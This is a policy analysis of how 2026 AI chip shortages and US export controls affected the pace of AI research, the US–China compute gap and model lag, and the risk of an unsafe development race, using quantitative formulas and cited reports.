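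The evidence from Anthropic is broader but harder to check. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Adding other developers' models to the analysis lowers the estimate to 1.4.

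METR also guessed that AI, by doing or speeding up research, accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called the figure very uncertain. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which would have put them below the threshold in the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which seems to contradict the claim about algorithms.

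Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A company may therefore use an enormous amount of compute working out how to train its final model with fairly little. Anyone who looks only at the final training run would badly underestimate how much a chip shortage can slow AI progress.

### A formula for research with fewer chips

One way to estimate the effect is a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

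pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Software progress means better methods, which the earlier formula for effective compute represents with the multiplier A. Labour is the work of human or AI researchers, and research compute is the compute they use to test their ideas. The exponents set how much each input matters. They add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace, while doubling only one less than doubles it.

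Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what Anthropic might mean by a fourfold gain in productivity from one of its models. If research compute stayed the same, four times as much labour would raise the pace of AI progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or only about 2.1.

Suppose a shortage leaves developers with 30% less research compute than they would otherwise have had, and labour does not change. The pace of software progress falls to 0.7^0.45, or about 85%, of what it would have been. Progress that would have taken 24 months takes 24 ÷ 0.85, or about 28 months. The table shows the same calculation for other cuts. Its last column assumes that compute is a strict bottleneck, so a 30% cut in compute reduces the pace by 30%.

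| Loss of research compute | Pace under the formula | Time for 24 months of progress | Time if compute is a strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 25 months | 27 months |
| 30% | 85% | 28 months | 34 months |
| 50% | 73% | 33 months | 48 months |
| 80% | 48% | 50 months | 120 months |

The exponents are rough. In a separate calculation about Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra treats labour and experimental compute as about equally important. The formula also keeps compute's exponent at 0.45 however much labour there is, which may be its most doubtful feature now that AI systems do so much of the work. If labour becomes very plentiful and cannot easily replace experiments, compute becomes the main limit and the true figure moves towards the last column. Forethought's formula works this way, with a ceiling of about 32 on what unlimited labour can achieve.

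A chip shortage can shrink the final training run as well as slow software research. Suppose that better methods and larger training runs each triple effective compute every year, as in the earlier example. A 15% slowdown in software alone would then stretch 24 months of overall progress to 26, since training compute would keep growing as before. If the final training run is also 30% smaller than planned, that adds about two more months, bringing the total back to 28. The delay from slower research keeps growing for as long as the shortage lasts, while the smaller training run adds its delay only once.

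A 30% loss may be too high an estimate for the 2026 shortage, though. Suppose research compute would have quadrupled in a year with unlimited chip supply, but only tripled. At the end of the year, it would be 25% lower than it would have been without the shortage, and software progress would be 12% slower. But because the gap opened gradually, the average loss over the year would be only about 6%, or three weeks of progress. If the same thing happened the next year, the gap would widen and delay progress by about two more months. A shortage during rapid growth can therefore hurt companies and still barely move the arrival date. The fourfold figure is a guess, because I know of no published estimate of how fast research compute would have grown without the shortage.

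### How much of the acceleration came from compute

Even if AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, Tadepalli thinks it is misleading to conclude that chips had little to do with it. When AI makes researchers K times more productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and a sensible company will give them more compute. If compute can be bought at a constant price, the best response under the formula is to expand research compute K times as well. The pace then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

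Labour accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45% on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI and about 36% to extra research compute. Tadepalli therefore concludes that AI's share is under half, and that limits on research compute would be a more useful form of regulation than METR's figure implies.

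Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But this finding does not answer Tadepalli, because training compute differs from research compute, as Kaplan's remarks make clear.

Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If the extra experiments were worth running only because AI had made researchers more productive, METR can reasonably credit AI with the results. But the effect of a shortage depends more on what would have happened without the extra chips. Suppose that the pace of software progress doubled because AI doubled researchers' productivity and the company responded by doubling their compute. If a shortage had kept research compute constant, the pace would have risen by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The shortage would have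 removed more than half of the speed-up, even though AI was the original cause of all of it.

But the shortage also creates a problem for Tadepalli's argument, which works best if a company can buy more compute without paying much more for each unit. That was hardly the case in 2026, when H100 rents were up and, CNAS reports, TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. If the cost of an additional unit of compute rose 2.5-fold with each doubling of a company's research compute, the company would expand much less, and labour's share of the joint increase would be about 80% instead of 55%. The true figure for Anthropic depends on what it paid for compute and how much compute it diverted from its own customers, and neither is public.

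*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that compute kept up. Cotra works out how much AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers if compute grew no faster than before. For capabilities to improve twice as fast, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because they are only one of the two factors in effective compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. After allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

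If research compute had also grown twelvefold in response, as Tadepalli's simplest case implies, software progress should have become about 12 times faster, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Nothing METR published suggests a speedup close to that. So either the staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or Anthropic's research compute fell far behind what its researchers could have used. Self-reports are weak evidence, but a large unmet demand for compute would be expected during a shortage. Such unmet demand would mean that scarce chips were already slowing Anthropic's research in 2026, even though the company was moving faster than ever.

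### Why 2026 is a poor experiment

The acceleration doesn't prove that chip shortages are unimportant, mainly because a change in chip supply takes a year or more to affect finished models. The shortage became severe around the end of 2025, so most of the models behind the 2026 acceleration used chips that companies had bought earlier. A shortage can delay small experiments almost at once, but this one should affect finished models mostly from late 2026 onwards.

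The causes of the acceleration are also in dispute, and some proposed causes have little to do with either chip supply or automated research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a simple explanation for OpenAI's sudden improvement: the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated ideas and spare computing capacity at once. As support, gw cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a new model around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw treats this as the default explanation rather than established fact. If it is right, OpenAI's jump resembles the one that people fear after a pause, and it is little evidence of how fast the company could have kept improving on scarce chips.

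Epoch AI found that the industry's best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies started to train models to reason at length. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same change in method, made later. This is partly consistent with METR's account, which accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the early part of the acceleration.

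Even with the causes sorted out, the measurements are too imprecise to reveal a modest slowdown. If the shortage reduced Anthropic's pace by 15%, then without it METR would have found progress 2.35 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or of 3, so both results are well within its uncertainty. Rapid progress also partly caused the shortage, so the two would have occurred together even if the shortage slowed research considerably.

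AI progress can accelerate while chips are scarce, as it did in 2026. But chip supply did not fall that year, so 2026 is not evidence about how a fall in supply would affect progress.

### What data would settle the question

The best evidence would be a monthly record of how much compute each leading developer uses for experiments, final training runs and serving customers. Researchers could then check whether progress slows in the months after research compute falls short of plan. Delays in opening a data centre because of a flood or a failed power transformer would be especially useful, since they would be unrelated to how well the research was going. A company could also run an experiment, giving randomly chosen teams 30% less compute for a few months and comparing their results with those of other teams. This would miss company-wide effects, but it would be far better than guessing the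 exponents.

Some of these data already exist. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw figures for Anthropic's training compute in each area of its work, along with internal measures of progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and includes a first snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. A series of snapshots could show whether progress changes when the allocation does, which a single snapshot cannot.

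Companies would also have to agree on what counts as research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a way to classify work under limits on AI development. They would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little, because companies under a limit would have a reason to label such research as something else. Overcounting is sensible for a rule, but it could distort an estimate of the exponents if the wrongly included work grows at a different rate from the rest.

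Progress is easier to track now that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their pretraining loss. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, so a study would also need scores on difficult tasks.

The estimated delay could vary several-fold depending on the exponent on research compute. A 30% shortfall in research compute adds less than two months to 24 months of software progress if the exponent is 0.2, and almost seven months if it is 0.7.

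## Whether export controls changed who reaches the frontier

Unlike a general shortage, export controls are supposed to slow only Chinese developers. Two measures help show whether they have: the compute gap between American and Chinese developers, and the lag, meaning how many months a Chinese model takes to match the best American one. Estimates from 2026 mostly suggest that American developers had five to nine times as much compute and that the lag was about six months. Judging what the controls achieved therefore requires explaining how Chinese developers stayed that close with so much less compute.

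### Estimating the compute gap

Researchers estimate each country's AI compute by counting the chips available to it, mostly from sales and shipment data, and multiplying the number of each type by its speed. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. The Chinese total consisted of 790,000 A800s and H800s from before the 2023 rule, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million of Huawei's Ascend chips. The chips in the United States are faster on average, so the gap in compute was larger than the roughly threefold gap in chip numbers. The count left out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

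Huawei's output is particularly uncertain. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites estimates of 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips for that year. Huawei also had nearly three million dies that TSMC had illicitly made for it in 2023 and 2024. To avoid underestimating Huawei, McGuire doubled the highest public estimate and assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls even as Huawei's output grows because Nvidia is also making more chips and improving them faster. According to the two companies' published plans, the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

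Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's output is roughly one twenty-fifth (4%) of Nvidia's, the same share McGuire got from his generous assumptions. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, the compute gap would therefore be heading for a factor of 25 or more. The gap is much smaller because they also use Nvidia chips that they have bought legally, smuggled or rented. It depends at least as much on what the United States permits and fails to prevent as on what Chinese fabs can make.

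National estimates of the gap are closer together. The AI Futures Project has used a fivefold gap, Dan Wang gives sevenfold in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack gives ninefold. The estimates may differ partly in which chips they include. Chinese firms were getting roughly 30% of their AI compute abroad before the November rule, so a ninefold gap that counted only chips inside China would shrink to 6.3 times once chips rented abroad were included.

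Researchers can also compare single sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment and has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. This gap of about 14 times is well above the national one, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips perform less computation per megawatt.

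### Estimating the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and look up when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

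Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. In a reply on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), StanislavKrym notes that it scored 162 on the index, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had been the first model to exceed that score, on 23 April. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore lagged by six months, slightly less than China's average.

This number is imprecise. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its 90% confidence interval for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is nearly five points wide, equivalent to about four months of progress at that rate. The choice of tests also matters. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 benchmark results. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counts 30 on which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but only 12 on which it beat the newer Claude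 Fable 5. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. A security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not released, and American companies have unreleased models too.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is advancing. A model that is eight points behind is about seven months behind if the frontier rises 14 points a year, but only about three and a half months behind if it rises 28. American progress accelerated in 2026, so even if the lag stayed at six months, the difference in what the two countries' models can do could be growing.

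### Why a large compute gap produces a small lag

Part of the answer is arithmetic. AI developers increase their compute so quickly that having several times less of it puts a company back by months, not decades. If both sides grow at the same rate and use the same methods, then

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

McGuire reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, a much smaller ratio than the national one because more companies share the American total. If the Chinese developer's compute grows 4.2-fold a year, it will have enough to match today's American training run in 10 or 11 months. If better methods also triple effective compute every year, as in the earlier examples, effective compute grows 12.6-fold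 a year and the lag falls to six months, which is about what the index shows.

The formula is crude, and its match with the index is partly luck. But it explains why even large changes in the compute gap have modest effects on the lag. With growth of 12.6-fold a year, doubling the gap adds only about three months.

It also assumes that Chinese developers get new methods as soon as American ones do. If each side had to discover everything for itself, the one with less compute would do slower research and keep falling further behind. Parrack estimates that having 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, a Chinese developer working entirely alone would fall nearly six months further behind each year. The lag has shown no sign of growing that fast, so Chinese developers must be either unusually good at inventing methods or getting many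 of them from the leaders. DeepSeek is the best evidence for the first explanation, but it is also consistent with the second.

### DeepSeek and efficient methods

DeepSeek released the large language model V3 in late December 2024, and in January 2025 built on it to make R1, a model trained to reason at length. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes R1 as comparable to OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the compute cost. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models only four months before R1. V3 included several new techniques that made it cheaper to train and run. Part of its efficiency comes from a design called a mixture of experts, which divides the network into many parts and uses only a few for each piece of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time.

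Efficient methods let a developer get more out of whatever compute it has. DeepSeek published its techniques, so American companies could apply them to many more chips. Efficiency therefore helps a follower match last year's leading models with less compute, but does little to help it reach the next frontier first. Many people nonetheless took DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that the controls had failed.

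DeepSeek's own staff thought they still needed advanced chips. According to AI Frontiers, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. McGuire notes that the company again described compute as its main constraint in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. That same month, The Information reported that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of Nvidia chips that smugglers had dismantled abroad and brought into China. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia called this far-fetched. If the report is true, DeepSeek still relied on restricted chips, although its admirers thought it could do without them.

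The controls did more to limit how many people could use R1 than how good it was. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service soon after the release, which AI Frontiers attributes to a lack of chips for serving customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more easily than a single training run. One company can usually collect enough chips to train one good model, but it is much harder to serve millions of customers, run thousands of experiments and train the next model all at once.

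This suggests that the lag of the single best model is a poor measure of the controls' effects. It is still the right measure for judging who could first build a dangerous system, since one model may be enough.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer train a model on a stronger model's answers without repeating most of the trial and error behind them. Export controls on chips do little to prevent this.

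Training on American models' output seems to be widespread in China. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much anyone learned from them.

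A better indication is an internal DeepSeek estimate from October 2026, reported by The News International. The company's researchers estimated that their lag of roughly three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation entirely. By the formula above, an extra three to six months is equivalent to making the compute gap two to four times as large. So if the researchers are right, distillation has helped DeepSeek as much as having two to four times as many chips would have. They may be wrong, but they have little reason to exaggerate to each other how much they depend on American models.

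tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that China produces itself and those it gets from the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, researchers returning home, training environments bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation because it is probably important and comparatively easy to stop. Their division also shows why today's lag is a bad guide to what would happen in an American slowdown, when Chinese developers would have to rely more on their own chips and ideas.

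### Concentrating compute in one developer

CSIS argues against comparing national totals, because China needs only one developer with enough chips to match the American leaders. The arithmetic, at least, supports this. If the US has nine times as much compute as China, China has a tenth of the two countries' combined compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China gave nearly all its chips to DeepSeek, DeepSeek would have roughly as many as OpenAI.

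CSIS thought China could already combine smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips into clusters of 100,000, the size of the largest American clusters at the time, and could perhaps keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000–500,000. It expected this approach to fail eventually, because a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030, more than China could get from those sources.

There is little sign yet that China has concentrated its compute in this way. One of its largest sites has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. This is not conclusive, because developers can split training between several sites or rent compute abroad. But in 2025 AI Frontiers described China's compute as spread across many medium-sized data centres that state-owned companies ran badly, and cited media reports that up to 80% of the country's AI chips might be idle. To use those chips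 for one developer, Beijing would have to take them from companies and local governments that want them, and make several incompatible types of chip work together.

Concentration is still the easiest way for the lag to shrink suddenly without any change in the compute gap. A government convinced that superintelligence was near would have a strong reason to try it, and if it did, the controls would have less effect on who reaches the frontier when that mattered most.

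### Who gets the chips during a shortage

Some of the compute gap would exist without any controls, because a shortage favours the buyers with the most money. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

The H200 decision shows how a shortage and an export control interact. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the January 2026 rule could have allowed up to a million H200s into China. Those chips would have given Chinese developers about four times the compute that China could produce domestically that year. The paper also examines when such sales would leave American customers with fewer chips.

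Selling chips already in a warehouse to China takes them from American customers only if one of those customers wants them at the price offered to China. IFP found weak evidence of such demand. Sales of the H200 and its predecessor outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 at the end of 2025, as buyers moved to newer chips.

Selling newly made chips to China reduces American supply only if Chinese and American orders need the same input, that input is scarce, and American customers would otherwise have got it. IFP thinks all three conditions almost certainly held in 2026. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Nvidia's newer B200 needs eight of the same kind, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would have been enough for 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is much faster, the United States would lose 1.7 units of computing power for each unit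 China gained. This is an upper limit, since it assumes that HBM makers could not produce any more. But in March 2026, while Nvidia waited for Beijing to approve imports, it reportedly moved H200 production capacity to its next generation of chips for American customers, which is the trade-off IFP describes.

In a shortage, the United States loses 1.7 units of compute for each unit China buys, but this loss has only a small effect on the ratio between them because the United States starts with so much more. Suppose the United States has 70 units and China has 10, and China buys H200s worth two units. If chips are plentiful, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 7 to 5.8. In a shortage, the United States also loses 3.4 units and the ratio falls to 5.6, so most of the change still comes from China's gain.

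The wording of the January rule matters more, because it required Nvidia to certify that its exports would neither delay American orders nor use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. If IFP is right, nobody could honestly certify this for new H200s in 2026. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore stop their export whenever chips were short and allow it again when supply recovered.

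The memory shortage has also hurt Huawei more than Nvidia. McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei could have produced as many as 1.5 million AI chip dies in 2025 but only 200,000–300,000 finished chips, because it could not get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). American chip designers had to pay more for memory during the shortage, but the export controls barred Huawei from buying it legally.

### Two futures for the compute gap

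Rhodium Group projects two scenarios, counting rented and smuggled chips as well as those that Chinese firms own. If President Trump makes deals with Beijing and loosens the controls, the compute gap peaks at seven in 2027. If Washington enforces the controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences, the gap rises from six to 12 that year. The gap by 2030 also depends on Chinese chip production.

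The last column of this table converts the projected gaps into lags using the formula above, assuming growth of 12.6-fold a year. The lags themselves are too long because they use national totals rather than the leading developers' compute, but the differences between them are more informative.

| Scenario | Compute gap | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing, 2027 | 7 | 9 months |
| Deals, 2030, slow Chinese production | 5 | 8 months |
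| Deals, 2030, fast Chinese production | 3 | 5 months |
| Strict enforcement, 2027 | 12 | 12 months |
| Strict enforcement, 2030, slow Chinese production | 17 | 13 months |
| Strict enforcement, 2030, fast Chinese production | 5 | 8 months |

If AI surpasses the best human researchers in 2027, the choice between these policies will change the lag at that point by less than three months. Even that overstates the effect, because models finished in 2027 will partly reflect chips that developers already had in 2026. The choice matters more if AI reaches that level around 2030, but by then the growth of Chinese chipmaking could matter as much as American policy. The formula may understate the value of compute once AI systems do most of the research, because the country with more chips could then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

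### The squeeze of November 2026

Two changes set Chinese developers back in the autumn of 2026. American companies got better at blocking distillation, and on 19 November the United States restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said that defences against distillation were part of the reason and the new rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. It had also cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The News International.

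Slower releases increase a company's average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. If a company releases a model every six months, its best model is three months old on average. If it releases one a year, the average age is six months. Another Chinese company may fill the gap. Z.AI itself released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

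These reports are forecasts from unnamed people, and a company hoping for a looser rule has a reason to overstate the harm. The lag had not visibly grown by then. Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind in October, and DeepSeek had estimated its own lag at three to six months when it released V4 earlier in the year. If the restrictions work, the effect will show up in models released in 2027.

### What would have happened without the controls

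American developers already led before October 2022, so the controls are not the reason every frontier model since then has been American. At most, they widened the lead. Nobody can tell by how much, because the number of chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market is unknown.

Spending gives a rough estimate of the controls' effect. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If they had been able to buy the same chips at the same prices, those budgets would eventually have produced a compute gap of about fourfold instead of ninefold, which by the formula would have shortened the lag by about four months. The true effect could easily be larger, because the budgets also depend on the controls. McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies invest so little mainly because they cannot get the chips to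 fill new data centres. Brookings, however, lists limited capital as a separate constraint, particularly for start-ups.

The controls on chipmaking tools may have had a larger effect that isn't yet visible in the lag. AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had received its EUV machine in 2019, it would probably have bought many more and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Western chipmakers might then have invested less, for fear of being undercut. China might have little use for Nvidia's chips by now, and American rules about renting or smuggling them would matter little.

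Models released in 2027 will provide the first good test, though a messy one. If the United States enforces the November rule and American companies keep blocking distillation, the lag on Epoch AI's index should grow from about six months to a year or more by the end of 2027, assuming compute and distillation matter as much as these estimates imply. If the lag is still six months despite both measures, Chinese developers are better at inventing methods than the controls' supporters believe, or they have concentrated their chips.

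Distillation and remote access became harder at almost the same time, so a growing lag would not by itself show which one caused it. Comparing companies would help, because a developer that relied on rented chips should be hurt most by the new rule, while one that trained on its own chips but relied heavily on distillation should be hurt most by the blocks on distillation. Researchers should measure the lag in index points as well as months, because if American progress keeps accelerating, a Chinese developer could fall much further behind in ability while the lag in months hardly changed.

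## Whether export controls made the race more dangerous

The export controls may have lengthened the American lead, but they also gave China a reason to resent it. A longer lead lets the leading developer be more careful, while a more hostile rival is more willing to take risks to overtake it. Whether the controls made the race more dangerous depends largely on which effect is bigger.

### A model of the race

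*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, while losing teams do no harm, however reckless they were.

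Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the others are doing.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is large, the best team is usually too far ahead for a rival to catch up by dropping precautions. For two teams at full enmity that know each other's capabilities, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster at µ = 1, 42% at µ = 2 and 23% at µ = 4.

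This table uses the same formulas with µ = 2 to show how the other factors matter.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. But extra teams lower the risk if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

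The surprising result is that a race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome, but a team that sees a rival just behind it has a clear reason to cut them. The United States and China are closer to knowing each other's capabilities than to knowing nothing, because public benchmarks show roughly how far apart their models are.

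### Two teams and an export control

When both teams know all the capabilities, the more capable one wins, and its safety depends on its lead:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That would give it about a 20% chance of a success it values at 1, worth about 0.2. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success it values at 0.5, also worth 0.2. The follower therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety to win, but it would gain if the leader were any more careful. So the leader stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

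An export control that slows the follower can change both numbers.

| | Lead | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Control doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Control doubles the lead and raises enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Control adds half to the lead and doubles enmity | 0.3 | 1.0 | 70% |

In the model, the risk depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so an export control makes the race safer if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity. The model does not determine whether it will. Only the follower's enmity matters here, because the follower decides whether to gamble. American hostility towards China therefore raises the risk only if it makes China more hostile in return.

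Rough figures favour the controls. Chinese AI models are about six months behind American ones, and Chinese companies' 2025 budgets suggest that the lag would have been about two months if they could have bought American chips freely. On those figures, the controls tripled the lead. Chinese enmity would also have had to triple to cancel the benefit. Enmity cannot exceed 1 in the model, so it would have had to start below about a third. It probably started higher, because the rivalry over AI was well established before 2022.

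This is not strong evidence, because the model leaves out a lot. The follower in the model can only cut its own safety, but a real government that is losing can also steal models, sabotage data centres or move against Taiwan, and a longer lead might make those options more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues also set aside enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than see a rival win. They list several refinements, including uncertain information about capabilities and a race that unfolds over time. Uncertainty could make a large lead less useful, since a follower that overestimates its own position may gamble when a better-informed one would not.

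### China's spending and its refusal of American chips

China was already spending heavily on chips before October 2022. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in state support from 2014 to 2030, but that total covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether spending sped up after the controls. The national chip funds suggest it did, but only modestly.

China seems to have changed what it spends on chips more than how much it spends. In early 2025 its overall chip investment dipped slightly, while its spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53%. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading a network of over 2,000 companies that aimed to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that this date was not credible for the most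 advanced chips. Even so, one would expect a country to shift its spending towards equipment if it could no longer count on buying foreign tools.

Beijing's attitude to American chips changed more clearly. Before the controls, Chinese companies bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia. By 2026 the Chinese government was turning down chips that Washington was willing to sell. After the Beijing summit in May, President Trump said China had not approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to", according to an account from Fudan University. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of "a paucity of orders" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both men were defending their own policy, but Chinese analysts also describe a move away from American chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances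 domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes one who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up that move, though he says some companies had planned to use the H200 to run their models.

This refusal counts against the claim that the controls set China racing towards superintelligence. A government desperate to get there first would take every H200 it could, because each one adds compute now, while a domestic chip industry takes years to develop. Beijing may have refused because it fears hidden backdoors or another cutoff by Washington, but a government that expected the race to end by 2028 would have less reason to worry about supplies in the 2030s. The refusal suggests that Beijing cares more about independence than about winning in the next year or two.

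China has retaliated mostly through trade. Liu and Lee cite its restrictions on critical mineral exports and its complaint against the United States at the World Trade Organization. Both are signs of real hostility, but neither causes Chinese developers to skip safety tests.

### Talks on AI safety

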